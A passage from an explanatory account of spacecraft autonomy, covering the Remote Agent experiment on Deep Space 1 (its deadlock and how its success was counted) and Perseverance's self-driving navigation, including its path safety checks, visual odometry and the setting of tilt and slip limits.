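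Nayak and colleagues treat this decision as strong evidence that the mission team had come to trust the software, but the lack of time explains it equally well. The decision meant that the software's first use in space included onboard planning and engine control, without the gradual increase in autonomy that the experimenters had designed.

Telemetry confirmed at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May that the run had begun. The people watching soon became worried, because a graph of the planner's search showed it undoing its choices much more often than it had the day before. They had run it on the ground then, under what they thought were identical conditions, and the search had advanced fairly steadily. In flight, the planner still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the spacecraft and the ground computer had different versions of the file listing the asteroid goals, so the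 planner had been solving a slightly different problem in each run.

Bernard and colleagues took the episode to show that the planner could cope with late changes to its goals. They also admitted that their discomfort resembled the objections of people who distrusted autonomy. Engineers can check a command sequence against the clock, but a planner may reach a good result by unfamiliar steps. In this case, the experts could not immediately tell whether an unfamiliar search meant trouble. The result gave them reason to trust the planner but less reason to trust the preparations, because nobody had noticed that the two files differed.

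The run then went as intended for most of a day. Remote Agent responded to the simulated camera fault, made a new plan, turned the spacecraft to photograph asteroids while out of contact with Earth, and started the engine. At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, the team realised that Remote Agent had failed to turn the engine off.

The probe was healthy and in no apparent danger. Telemetry showed that Remote Agent was still running but that its plan had stopped advancing. The team sent the executive individual commands to collect more information, and then ended the run. They estimated that they had met about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives.

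### Two threads waiting for each other

The executive contained several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the same processor. The order of the turns can vary from one run to the next. Two threads had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe an error of exactly the same form that they had found in 1997, in another part of the executive. A monitoring thread was supposed to sleep until something changed and then wake to check for problems. It could fail as follows:

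1. The monitoring thread checks a counter, finds that nothing has changed and is about to go to sleep.
2. Before it does, the processor switches to another thread.
3. The other thread records a change and sends a wake-up signal, which has no effect because the monitoring thread is still awake.
4. The monitoring thread resumes and goes to sleep, although the change it should respond to has already happened.

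The usual fix is a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. If the check and the decision to sleep are in the same critical section, no signal can arrive between them. The code that failed in flight lacked this protection.

According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the error. A fault that occurs at random in one run out of 1,000 still has about a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in 3,000 runs, and that calculation assumes that the tests resemble the flight. Havelund and colleagues report that the deadlock depended on unlikely timing conditions that nobody had anticipated during testing.

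They had found the 1997 error with a model checker, a program that explores every order in which the threads of a simplified model can run, whereas ordinary testing tries only the orders that happen to come up. Ron Garret, who worked on the executive, recalled in CoRecursive's *LISP in Space* that its programming language was meant to rule out such errors and that the team had a formal proof of its safety. But the 1997 analysis covered only some of the executive's core services, and the fatal error was in another part of the code. Searching the rest of the code for the same pattern might have found it two years before the flight.

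### The second run

By late afternoon on 18 May, the team had found the cause and written a software patch. They also designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives, then built and tested it overnight in about ten hours. The next day, the mission team accepted the run but refused to send the patch because it had not been tested enough.

Refusing the patch was reasonable. Without it, the known danger was another stall, which the team could handle by disabling Remote Agent. They also had a procedure for meeting most of the objectives even if the deadlock recurred. A hurried change to the software could have introduced an unknown error. The team also argued that the deadlock was unlikely to recur in six hours, but this argument was weaker because it relied on the ground runs, which had given no warning of the deadlock the first time.

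Remote Agent took control again on Friday, 21 May, and was tested with three more simulated failures. It restarted an electronics unit that had apparently stopped communicating. When a sensor gave a false reading, it correctly traced the fault to the sensor and not the device being measured. Then a thruster appeared to be stuck off. Livingstone narrowed the fault to one of two valves but could not tell which, so it recommended a way of controlling the probe that would work in either case.

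An unplanned problem arose when Remote Agent began starting the ion engine. A message confirming a change in the engine's state was lost somewhere between the flight software and the manager program. Nayak and colleagues write that Remote Agent responded correctly by halting the start-up commands, but from then on its estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The developers had known that a lost message could cause this error. Sending the readings repeatedly would have corrected the estimate, but they had thought this unnecessary for a short experiment. When they published their report in 2000, they still did not know why the message had been lost.

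Like Schiaparelli's landing software, Remote Agent was now using incorrect information about the spacecraft. This time the mistake was harmless, and the software completed the rest of the run. The developers said they had met all their objectives.

### What counted as success

The objectives were a list of abilities for Remote Agent to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board, replanning after a simulated failure and carrying out a command from Earth. The list set no standard for how often each ability should work, so the experiment could meet every objective even though the software had lost control of its plan within a day.

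Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for 29 hours in the first run and six in the second, by JPL's count. About nine of the 29 hours came after the team noticed that the plan was stuck, so Remote Agent was carrying out plans for at most about 26 hours across both runs. That is far too short to estimate how reliably it would have worked over a mission lasting years.

All four hardware failures in the tests were simulated, and the engineers knew the faults in advance and had included them in the models. The tests were still useful because Remote Agent had to identify the faults from readings and respond on a real spacecraft, but they were weaker evidence about faults nobody had imagined. The two unplanned problems were both in software, and Remote Agent repaired neither. JPL's announcement after the flight nevertheless praised it for diagnosing its own problems. Bernard and colleagues give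 a more modest account, in which people found the deadlock using detailed telemetry.

The experiment also did not show that Remote Agent could reduce the number of people needed to run a mission, because its developers watched it around the clock. The best evidence that it could is how quickly they prepared the second run. Pandurang Nayak, one of the project's managers, told JPL that a ground team would have needed days to produce a new plan without the onboard planner. This was an estimate, since nobody timed a ground team on the same task.

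Most of what is known about the flight comes from the developers, who had an interest in a favourable verdict. But they reported the faults openly, and Havelund's group at NASA Ames traced the deadlock without talking to the people who had debugged it. The flight showed that software could turn goals into plans and carry them out on a distant spacecraft, and that people could interrupt it, question it and restart it.

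### After Deep Space 1

An improved version of Livingstone had a longer trial on Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite launched in 2000. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*, a Space.com report, describes how engineers gave the software a model of the satellite's two cameras and fed it false readings. By the time of the report, it had performed well in 14 of 15 planned failures, and it correctly worked out that a camera cover had failed to open. It diagnosed only the imaging system, a much smaller job than monitoring a whole spacecraft.

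The satellite also carried software that could choose what to observe. In one test, it scanned Mount Erebus in Antarctica with a heat-sensitive camera and picked out the lava lake at the summit for closer study. A planner with a different design from Remote Agent's scheduled the satellite's observations for more than 12 years. NASA later used related planning software to schedule image processing on IPEX, a cube-shaped satellite about 10 centimetres across. JPL engineers also chose ASTERIA, a small space telescope, for trying out newer planning software.

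Years of routine use on Earth Observing-1 are much better evidence of reliability than 35 hours on Deep Space 1. But Earth Observing-1 and the other two satellites orbited Earth, where signals take a fraction of a second and operators can usually make contact within hours. Their operators could tolerate a stalled plan more easily than a team whose probe is approaching another planet.

Deep-space missions were slower to follow. In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Garret (2012) called the project a technological success but "a political disaster", and said that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since.

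NASA at first intended Remote Agent to control the whole Deep Space 1 mission. In March 1997, before the flight, the project switched to flight software from an earlier Mars mission and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment lasting at most six days. Garret blames poor management, saying that nobody was in charge of combining the work of four teams from three institutions. He also recalls resistance from people whose jobs depended on the existing way of running spacecraft, and admits that his own bluntness made enemies. These are one participant's memories, and they do not explain why later projects, run by other people, also held back from this kind of autonomy.

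Bernard and colleagues point to practical obstacles. Only one or two people on the team knew how to write a set of goals for Remote Agent. Any late change to a model needed so much new testing that the team sometimes prohibited the situation causing the problem instead of changing the model. The team also had no good way to predict how the software would behave in new circumstances, so they could not state precisely the limits within which it would act correctly. This was a serious obstacle because a project manager needs to know those limits before delegating decisions to the software.

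Reuse was also more complicated than the design suggested. Later missions were supposed to share the development cost of about $8 million by using the same reasoning programs. After the flight, however, the developers began rewriting those programs in other languages, so a new mission would have received software that was probably better but had never flown.

The benefits also depended on the mission. Between planets, a stored sequence is often good enough, so a planner adds little. It helps a rover more, because a rover's day is harder to predict. Perseverance has used an onboard planner since October 2023, more than 24 years after Remote Agent's flight, but the planner rearranges activities that people have already chosen.

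## Letting a rover choose its own path

Engineers can set clearer limits on driving than Remote Agent's developers could set on planning, because they can define a safe path with measurements, such as how far the rover may tilt and how much clearance it needs above the rocks. The rover also has better information than the people planning the drive on Earth, because its cameras show rocks too small to appear in pictures from orbit. But a bad path can strand the rover permanently, so engineers designed the software to reject any path that fails a cautious safety check.

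Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, chooses paths with software called ENav (Enhanced Navigation). People still decide where the rover goes. Verma and colleagues explain that planners use orbital pictures to draw a series of waypoints, keep-out zones that the rover may not enter, and keep-in zones that it may not leave. (In December 2025, engineers also tried waypoints from a generative AI model, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).) Planners also set a time limit, and a self-driven route normally ends when it runs out. Within these limits, the rover finds its own way from one waypoint to the next.

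### One metre at a time

McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, describe a cycle that the rover repeats about once every metre:

1. Two cameras on the mast photograph the ground ahead.
2. A second computer compares the two pictures and calculates the distance to most points in them.
3. The main computer adds the results to a height map centred on the rover.
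4. ENav ranks candidate paths by how quickly and smoothly they lead towards the waypoint.
5. ENav checks the highest-ranked paths for safety and picks one that passes.
6. The rover drives about a metre along that path.
7. The second computer compares new pictures with earlier ones to measure how far the rover really moved.

The distance calculation works because a nearby rock appears in noticeably different places in the left and right pictures, while a distant hill hardly shifts. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object that shifts by $d$ pixels is at a distance of

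$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

If $B$ is 40 centimetres and $f$ is 600 pixels (round, invented values), a rock 6 metres away shifts by 40 pixels and one 60 metres away by only 4. A one-pixel error in the measured shift then misplaces the near rock by about 15 centimetres and the far one by 12 to 20 metres.

This helps to explain why ENav plans over short distances. IEEE Spectrum, summarising a paper by ENav's developers Toupet, Ono and colleagues, reports that the software assesses about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover. It looks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*. People planning a drive from the rover's pictures also see less detail at a distance and cannot see behind rocks and ridges, whereas the rover gets a new view every metre.

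### Ranking the paths and checking them

The safety check takes up most of ENav's computing time. Perseverance has six wheels on a suspension of pivoting arms, so the height of each wheel affects how the body sits. To calculate exactly how the rover would settle on rough ground, a computer has to try one position after another until the geometry fits. Otsu and Ghosh (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, judged this too slow for the rover's processor and proposed a faster approximation called ACE.

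ACE draws a box around everywhere each wheel might end up, allowing for some slip. It finds the highest and lowest ground in each box, then uses these heights to calculate the furthest the body could tilt, the furthest the suspension could bend and the closest the belly could come to the ground. If a path is safe even in these worst cases, it is safe wherever in the boxes the wheels end up. The guarantee depends on an accurate height map and on boxes large enough to cover the rover's actual slip.

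Suppose ENav has only three candidate paths to a waypoint 6 metres away. It requires at least 25 centimetres of clearance under the rover's belly and a tilt of no more than 16 degrees, the limits Perseverance used for roughly its first three years. The other numbers are invented.

| Path | Estimated time | Worst case found by ACE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, over a rock | 4 minutes | Gap of 20 cm under the belly | Rejected |
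| Curve to the left, along a slope | 5 minutes | Tilt of 7 degrees, no rocks under the belly | Chosen |
| Wide curve to the right | 7 minutes | Not calculated | Not needed |

The straight path ranks highest because it is quickest. It would take the rover over a rock 30 centimetres high, with the wheels passing on either side. The rover's belly is 60 centimetres above level ground, which would leave a gap of 30 centimetres. But the wheel boxes contain a hollow 10 centimetres deep, and if the wheels settled into it, the gap would shrink to 20 centimetres. ENav therefore rejects the path, even though the wheels might well miss the hollow.

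On the left-hand path, the ground under the left wheels could be up to 30 centimetres higher than the ground under the right wheels. With the wheels 2.4 metres apart, the rover would tilt by about 7 degrees:

$$\arctan\left(\frac{0.3}{2.4}\right) \approx 7^\circ$$

That is well within the limit, so ENav takes this path without checking the third. On more slippery ground, the boxes would be larger and might include a rock beside the left-hand path. ENav would then have to check the path on the right.

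In the example, ENav stops at the first safe path. *MLNav* (2022), a proposal for improving the software, describes a version that checks paths in order until it reaches a cutoff, then takes the best safe one it has found. In either version, if a good path is near the bottom of the list, ENav may have to run many slow checks to reach it, or may stop too soon and take a worse route.

*MLNav* and *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) both suggest using machine learning to rank promising paths higher. ACE would still check whether a path was safe, so a poor prediction could waste time or lead to a longer route, but the rover would not take a path that ACE rejected.

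### Planning the next step while driving

Curiosity stops to take pictures, process them and choose a path before each short move. Perseverance does most of this work while its wheels are turning. As the rover drives its second metre, for example, its navigation software, ENav, is choosing a path for the third.

The drawback is that the software works with old information. When ENav plans the third metre, the newest pictures in its height map were taken before the rover drove the first. ENav must also predict where the second metre will end, and the rover may slip along the way. It therefore rechecks the chosen path just before the third metre begins, using its latest estimate of the rover's position. McHenry and colleagues call these prediction errors one of the hardest problems in developing the system.

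If ENav cannot find a safe path quickly, the rover stops while the software keeps searching. If it finds none, the drive ends and people plan the next move. Verma and colleagues consider most of these early endings normal, because the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about when planning the drive.

### How far the rover really moved

A rover can count the turns of its wheels, but wheels spin in sand. Slip is the share of commanded wheel travel that does not become movement over the ground:

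$$\text{slip} = 1 - \frac{\text{actual distance}}{\text{commanded distance}}$$

If the wheels turn far enough for 1 metre and the rover advances 80 centimetres, slip is 20 per cent.

Perseverance measures the actual distance by visual odometry. The software picks out distinctive features in a pair of pictures, such as the edges of stones, and finds them again in a pair taken after the rover has moved. It uses the distance to each feature to calculate the change in the rover's position and orientation that best fits how the features shifted. The software uses this result to correct the estimate from the wheels. The rover is already making its next move by then, so the software adds the motion that the wheels and motion sensors have measured since the second pair was taken.

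*Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports that the rover used visual odometry for more than 99 per cent of its driving through sol 1710, in December 2025. The method worked 99.83 per cent of the time, but its failures came in clusters. In late 2024, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so uniform that the software could not find enough features to track. Visual odometry failed 34 times there, or 42 per cent of its failures in the mission.

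Two drives on that stretch ended early. For the third, planners turned off the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres, an exception the software could not have made for itself. They had reason to believe the ground was firm, and the rover's design specifications indicated that it could free itself even after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward.

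Visual odometry also helps with soft sand, which can have the same shape as firm ground and so doesn't show up on the height map. In 2005, Opportunity sank into a sand ripple that engineers named Purgatory Dune. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a proposal for more adaptable spacecraft, notes that people on Earth needed 39 sols to work out how to free it and carry out the plan. A rover that measures its slip with visual odometry can stop before it digs itself in so deeply, but people still have to work out how to free one that gets stuck.

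### Four driving modes

Planners can give Perseverance more or less freedom for each part of a drive. The figures below come from Maimone and colleagues and run through sol 1710.

| Mode | What the rover decides about its path | Distance | Share of total | Average speed | Most in one sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNGUARDED | Nothing; it follows the path people sent | 9,911 m | 23.42% | 82 m/h | 93 m |
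| GUARDED | Whether to stop before a hazard | 257 m | 0.61% | 91 m/h | 39 m |
| AVOID_KOZ | How to get round keep-out zones | 0 m | 0% | – | – |
| AVOID_ALL | How to get round keep-out zones and hazards it detects | 31,857 m | 75.28% | 93 m/h | 403 m |

The shares add up to slightly less than 100 per cent because the modes leave about 300 metres of the 42.3-kilometre total unaccounted for.

GUARDED lets the rover judge the ground but not change its route. AVOID_KOZ, which planners have never used on Mars, would let it change its route without judging the ground. Only AVOID_ALL lets it do both. Planners probably have little use for GUARDED because it requires the same image processing as AVOID_ALL but ends the drive at the first obstacle.

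The rover's average speed is slightly higher when it chooses its own path in AVOID_ALL mode. This does not mean the software drives better than the planners, because they often take over on the most difficult ground, as they did for two months in 2024. It matters more that AVOID_ALL is not slower. Verma and colleagues say the team often chooses autonomous driving because it takes about as long as the alternatives.

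### Was it 75 or 90 per cent?

Maimone and colleagues also write that Perseverance has done over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, which seems to conflict with the 75.28 per cent in AVOID_ALL. The difference lies in what counts as autonomous. Verma and colleagues, who use the same modes, include any distance covered in AVOID_ALL, in GUARDED, or in UNGUARDED while the rover was mapping the terrain. Through sol 1265, the total was

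$$75.08 + 0.61 + 15.31 = 91.00 \text{ per cent}$$

On the last 15.31 per cent, the rover built a map but followed the path people had sent instead of using the map to choose its own. The map may have been useful if a self-driven stretch came next.

The later figures fit the same definition. The total exceeds 90 per cent through sol 1710 only if mapping accounts for at least 14 of the 23 percentage points in UNGUARDED. Perseverance has therefore processed images of the terrain on more than 90 per cent of its journey and chosen its own path on about 75 per cent.

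Other accounts often fail to distinguish the two. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, says that Perseverance used ENav for about 90 per cent of its first 32.1 kilometres. That figure is too high if it means that ENav chose the path. IEEE Spectrum compares Perseverance's 90 per cent with 6.2 per cent for Curiosity. If Curiosity's figure covers only drives on which it avoided hazards by itself, the fairer comparison is 75 per cent for Perseverance with about 6 per cent for Curiosity, which is still a twelvefold difference.

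### Why earlier rovers drove themselves so little

Sojourner, which landed in 1997, could only react to obstacles as it met them, and it drove 104 metres in total. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, could build a map from stereo pictures and choose a path across it. *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* (Biesiadecki and Maimone, 2006) explains that operators could command each movement directly or let the software choose the movements, measure them and interpret the terrain. The two rovers used their self-driving software for only about 5 per cent of their distance, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026).

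Curiosity inherited most of its hazard detection from them, but its operators seldom used it because letting the rover choose its own path took time and energy that scientists wanted for other work. McHenry and colleagues report that Curiosity covers about 103 metres an hour on a path that people have chosen and checked. Visual odometry alone cuts this to 46 metres, and adding hazard avoidance cuts it to 11.3.

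Perseverance drives itself at 93 metres an hour, about eight times as fast as Curiosity. The wheels don't explain the difference, since both rovers have a top speed of 4.2 centimetres a second, or 151 metres an hour without stops, and McHenry and colleagues say the new wheel design made little difference to how the rover moves. However, wheel wear was one reason Curiosity's operators limited their use of self-driving, as JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover ‘Takes the Wheel’* (2021) explains.

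Perseverance has a second computer with a chip that engineers can configure for image processing, and it does in milliseconds the work that delays Curiosity. Perseverance's main processor is no faster than Curiosity's. Both rovers have the same model, with about the computing power of a late-1990s iMac, and routine housekeeping takes up half of its capacity. The main computer could take over the image processing if the second one failed, but Perseverance would drive much more slowly.

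Planning while driving accounts for a large part of the gain. Before launch, McHenry and colleagues estimated that Perseverance would be less than half as fast without it. That leaves a factor of at most four for the other changes. The effects are hard to separate because the changes depend on each other. For example, planning during a one-metre move is practical only if the image processing is quick. Better cameras also save time. Curiosity has to turn its mast in three directions to see enough ground, while Perseverance sees a 95-degree view at once and gets about five times as many distance measurements from it.

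ENav's main contribution is to let the rover drive in places where the old software would get stuck. Curiosity's software treats the rover as a disk large enough to contain its body whichever way it faces. A rover 3 metres long and 2.7 metres wide needs a disk just over 4 metres across, so the software would reject a 3.5-metre gap that the rover could drive straight through. ENav accounts for the rover's orientation and checks each wheel separately. It can also let the rover straddle a moderate-sized rock.

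McHenry and colleagues found that the disk hindered self-driving once rocks covered more than 7 per cent of the ground. At 15 per cent, the chance of finding a 100-metre path was close to zero. But Curiosity has mostly driven where rocks cover 7 per cent or less, so the disk cannot be the main reason its operators rarely used self-driving, and the slowness of self-driving is a better explanation.

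The floor of Jezero Crater, where Perseverance landed, was gentle enough for cautious settings to work for about three years. Those settings were too strict for the rougher ground the rover reached in 2024.

The missions also differ in how they use their time. Perseverance passed Curiosity's total distance in May 2025, after 1,519 sols compared with Curiosity's 4,554, so it had covered ground three times as fast. Mark Maimone, who works on rover driving at JPL, said in IFLScience's *Perseverance Just Completed a Marathon on Mars* that the science team decides how much time goes to driving. Perseverance's planners designed its mission around long drives between sampling sites. Their reference plan called for 12 kilometres in 85 sols of driving, while Curiosity had needed 1,187 sols of its mission to cover that distance.

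In a 2022 campaign that prioritised driving, the rover covered about 5 kilometres in 24 driving sols, an average of 201 metres each. It drove 95 per cent of the distance in autonomous mode.

### Crossing Snowdrift Peak

In 2023, Perseverance crossed Snowdrift Peak, a field of boulders about half a kilometre wide. *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, from JPL, reports that the planned route was 520 metres long and that the rover drove 759 metres. The crossing took six sols of autonomous driving. JPL estimates that Curiosity would have needed 18.

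That estimate is plausible, though nobody could test it. At 11.3 metres an hour, Curiosity would need 67 hours to drive 759 metres, or almost four hours on each of 18 sols. It might also have found no path through such dense boulders.

The benefit of letting Perseverance choose its own path is clearer from a comparison with drives that people planned for it. A comparison with Curiosity cannot isolate that benefit, because the two rovers differ in so many ways. At the 2024 average of 43 metres per sol for human-planned drives, Perseverance would also have taken about 18 sols to drive the same 759 metres. The close match is partly luck, because the ground was different and people might have chosen a shorter route. Still, it suggests that self-driving saved the mission about two weeks on half a kilometre of ground.

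### Driving records

Opportunity drove 219 metres in one sol in 2005, the most of any Mars rover before Perseverance. Its record for autonomous driving was 109 metres. Perseverance drove 347.7 metres on one sol in April 2023, choosing its own path for about 331 of them. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres, including 403 in AVOID_ALL mode.

That drive lasted about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), so the rover averaged 94 metres an hour, almost exactly its usual speed. It went further because people found ways to let it drive for longer. They scheduled the drive to start as soon as the motors were warm enough, worked out how late it could continue before the Sun shone into the cameras, and timed a check of the rover's orientation, which depends on the Sun's position, so that it would not delay the drive.

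In mid-October 2026, collectSPACE still listed 412 metres as Perseverance's longest single-day drive. On 11 October, according to NASA (2026), the rover passed Opportunity to become the vehicle that has driven farthest on another world. Its odometer reached 45.22 kilometres on sol 2,006, just past Opportunity's 45.16. Perseverance covered that distance in five and a half years, compared with almost 15 for Opportunity.

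However, total distance is a poor measure of self-driving ability. Perseverance averaged about 25 metres per sol through sol 1710, including sols when it did not drive. From then until the record, it averaged about 10 metres per sol, a distance it can drive in under seven minutes at its usual speed.

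## Setting and changing the limits on a self-driving rover

How far Perseverance drives in a sol also depends on the limits that planners set before the drive. ENav applies some of them in advance to reject paths that could be unsafe. Others are reactive. The rover takes a measurement as it drives and stops if the reading is too high. The figures here come from Verma and colleagues.

| Limit | Setting on Perseverance | What happens at the limit |
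|---|---|---|
| Planned tilt | 16 degrees at landing, 24 from August 2024 | ENav rejects the path and looks for another |
| Measured tilt | 25 degrees, checked eight times a second | The rover stops |
| Slip | 60 per cent at first, up to 80 per cent on some ground from October 2024 | The rover stops |
| Yaw (the direction the rover faces) | Varies with the drive | The rover stops if it has turned too far off course |
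| Motor current | 2.5 amps in one wheel's motor for more than 2 seconds | The motor slows to a halt and the drive ends |
| Keep-out zone | Drawn on a map for each drive | ENav goes round it, or ends the drive if it finds no way |
| Time | Varies with the drive | The drive ends normally |

Available energy also limits how long a rover can drive. Spirit and Opportunity typically had enough power for about four hours a day, according to Maimone (2009) in *Planetary Rover Systems*. Spirit's planners set a time of day when it had to stop, so it could take pictures before the afternoon relay session.

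A rover that reaches a reactive limit normally waits for the next command cycle, although planners can send commands in advance for faults they expect. Nobody on Earth can stop a rover in time, so engineers set the limits well short of danger. Spirit could tilt 45 degrees before tipping over, as Leger, Trebi-Ollennu and colleagues explain in *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations*. On sol 155 it stopped while climbing over a hummock because its tilt had passed 22 degrees. The team raised the limit for the next sol's drive.

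### What a slip limit saves

Maimone compares incidents with and without a slip check. At Purgatory Dune in 2005, Opportunity turned its wheels far enough to drive 50 metres but advanced only 2, a slip of 96 per cent. Freeing it took five weeks. On a later drive, visual odometry detected 44 per cent slip and the rover stopped after 5 metres of commanded travel, so the team lost only a day. Spirit once lost a week to a potato-sized rock jammed inside a wheel. Another time, it stopped at 90 per cent slip with rocks about to enter a wheel, and the team again lost only a day.

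If a needless stop delays the rover by one day and digging it out takes 35, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of getting stuck is above one in 35, or about 3 per cent. If the rover might never get out, a much smaller chance would justify stopping.

### Spirit at Troy

A slip check cannot prevent the first slip, because the software can measure slip only after the wheels start to lose their grip. In April 2009, Spirit was driving backwards, dragging a front wheel that had failed in 2006. At a place the team called Troy, its wheels broke through a thin crust into loose sand. *Spirit Mars Rover Mission* (Arvidson, Bell and colleagues, 2010) reports that the failed wheel had made soft slopes hard to climb and increased the slip.

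Leger and colleagues had already pointed out that Spirit's hazard detection could not recognise loose soil. People looking at the pictures could not see the sand under the crust either.

Spirit began to sink on sol 1886, when it moved 1.68 metres, and it moved 1.11 metres on sol 1889, according to NASA's *Spirit Slipping in Soft Ground, Sol 1889*. On sol 1891 it moved about 14 centimetres. JPL's *Spirit's View from Troy* records five more drives by sol 1899, which gained only a few centimetres in total, with slip above 99 per cent. The team then suspended driving. A limit could end any one of these drives, but people decided whether to order another, and they kept ordering drives for nearly two weeks after the wheels began to sink.

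The team spent the next six months planning an escape, partly by driving a test rover in a sandbox. For the first attempt, in November, it set a limit of less than one degree on changes in the rover's tilt. Spirit exceeded that limit and stopped in under a second, according to *Tilt Parameters End First Extrication Drive for Spirit* (2009). A rover with buried wheels can hardly start moving without tilting a little, though caution was reasonable on such uncertain ground. The team kept trying until early 2010, when it had to prepare Spirit for winter, but the rover never left Troy.

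### Holes in Curiosity's wheels

JPL explained in 2021 that Curiosity's self-driving system did not avoid a different hazard, the sharp rocks that punched holes in the rover's wheels. A small pointed rock can pass every check on tilt and clearance. The damage also builds up over many drives, so it may not exceed a limit on any single drive.

People had planned the great majority of Curiosity's route, so they had probably chosen most of the paths where rocks pierced its wheels. Better self-driving software would therefore not have prevented most of this damage.

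Operators responded by classifying the terrain more carefully and inspecting the wheels regularly. Engineers also wrote software to reduce the forces on the wheels. Curiosity has no sensors that measure these forces directly, so the software estimates how each wheel meets the ground from the suspension angles and the rover's motion. It then adjusts the wheels' speeds so they push against one another less. This slows the wear, although the software cannot identify sharp rocks.

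### From 16 degrees to 24

Maimone and colleagues explain that engineers based Perseverance's original 16-degree limit for planned tilt on the worst performance of Scarecrow, a test version of Curiosity, in dunes of pure sand. Slip was the main concern, since rovers usually lose their grip on a slope long before they are in danger of tipping over. ENav measures slope but cannot distinguish sand from rock, so the limit chosen for sand also applied on firm ground, where the rover could have climbed steeper slopes.

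Aerospace America reports that sand tests on Earth have consistently overestimated how well rover wheels grip on other worlds, because they do not account for the effect of weaker gravity on the sand itself.

The limit caused little trouble for three years. Then Perseverance reached steeper, rockier ground, and people had to plan its drives for two months. Maimone and colleagues write that self-driving was impossible from sol 1096, in March 2024, to sol 1159, while Verma and colleagues say only that it was unreliable. If those drives had matched the usual self-driven average distance, the rover would have travelled about 3 kilometres further, although the difficult ground accounts for part of the difference.

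In April, the mission formed the AutoNav Roundtable, a group of drive planners, engineers who analysed driving data and ENav developers. The team raised the tilt limit to 20 degrees on sol 1124. It also reduced the required clearance under the rover's belly from 25 to 20 centimetres, after confirming that the extra margin was unnecessary. ENav could now accept a path over a rock with a worst-case gap of 20 centimetres, which it would have rejected before.

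Raising the tilt limit was not enough to restore self-driving. People kept planning the drives for another 35 sols, until the rover reached a flat river valley.

In August 2024, Perseverance began climbing towards the crater rim on a slope of about 20 degrees. The first two drives stopped early, mainly because of the tilt, and the team raised the tilt limit to 24 degrees on sol 1246. It justified the change with a Monte Carlo study, in which the driving software steers a simulated rover across thousands of randomly varied landscapes and engineers count how often it succeeds or gets into trouble. The simulated rover still drove safely with the higher limit. Such a study can cover far more ground than a test rover, but it can reveal only the hazards that engineers have put into the simulation.

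The team left the limit on measured tilt at 25 degrees, so the rover would still stop at the same angle as before. But the steepest tilt ENav could plan for was now 1 degree below that limit instead of 9, so a small error in the height map was more likely to end a drive.

After the change, ENav stopped running out of paths. But between sols 1251 and 1264, four out of five drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much. The original limit had kept the rover off slopes where sand might make its wheels slip, and the rover now relied on the slip limit to end a drive when they did.

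### Summerland Trail

The next climb, Summerland Trail, lasted from 28 September to 21 October 2024. (Maimone and colleagues print the year as 2025, but the sol numbers correspond to 2024.) The slope began at 15 to 20 degrees and looked like loose ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before, so the team expected an easy drive. But the soil was much looser and gave the wheels very little grip.

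Planners wanted to raise the slip limit, but they could not do so safely without also enlarging the boxes that ENav checks around each wheel. ENav sizes these boxes using a slip table, which lists how much slip to expect at each angle of tilt. Suppose the rover commands a one-metre move and, for simplicity, slips only along its path. With up to 60 per cent slip, a wheel could end up anywhere from 0.4 to 1 metre ahead. With up to 80 per cent, the range is 0.2 to 1 metre, so the box has to be a third longer. Otherwise, the rover could settle on ground that ENav had not checked.

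Engineers had therefore prepared several slip tables from data collected by both rovers. Planners could choose a table that matched the slip on recent drives and raise the limit accordingly. However, larger boxes are more likely to contain a rock, so this works best on slippery slopes with few obstacles.

The team first used the new tables on Mars at Summerland Trail. Many drives still ended early. Planners noticed rocks showing through the soil on the hill's northern side and guessed that the ground there might be firmer. To reach it, they had Perseverance drive across the slope or backwards, and sometimes both. It often slid out of line on these drives, so they also let its heading vary more. The rover eventually reached the top.

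At Midtoya, another sandy area on the rim, slip exceeded 94 per cent on slopes of about 20 degrees. Scientists had wanted to study the bedrock there but decided to go elsewhere.

Soon after Summerland Trail, Perseverance's steering motors began stopping because of high current, although the ground was easy. Engineers traced the problem to settings they had changed earlier that year to protect the brakes. When a rock blocked a wheel from turning, the brakes could close while the motor was still moving, and the mission allowed each motor only five such events in its lifetime. One motor had already had three. The new settings prevented these events but unintentionally made the software stop monitoring some motors too soon. Engineers fixed the problem by changing another setting.

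### Twenty metres without a measurement

In late November, visual odometry kept failing on featureless ground. On sol 1342, it failed 21 times in 50 metres. For the next drive, on sol 1347, planners relaxed the check to require one successful measurement every 20 metres.

This change allowed a much larger error than the higher tilt limit did. If the wheels had begun to spin just after a successful measurement, they could have turned for almost 20 metres before the rover stopped, 40 per cent of the distance Opportunity's wheels turned at Purgatory Dune. Evidence that the ground was firm was a stronger safeguard than specifications suggesting that the rover could free itself.

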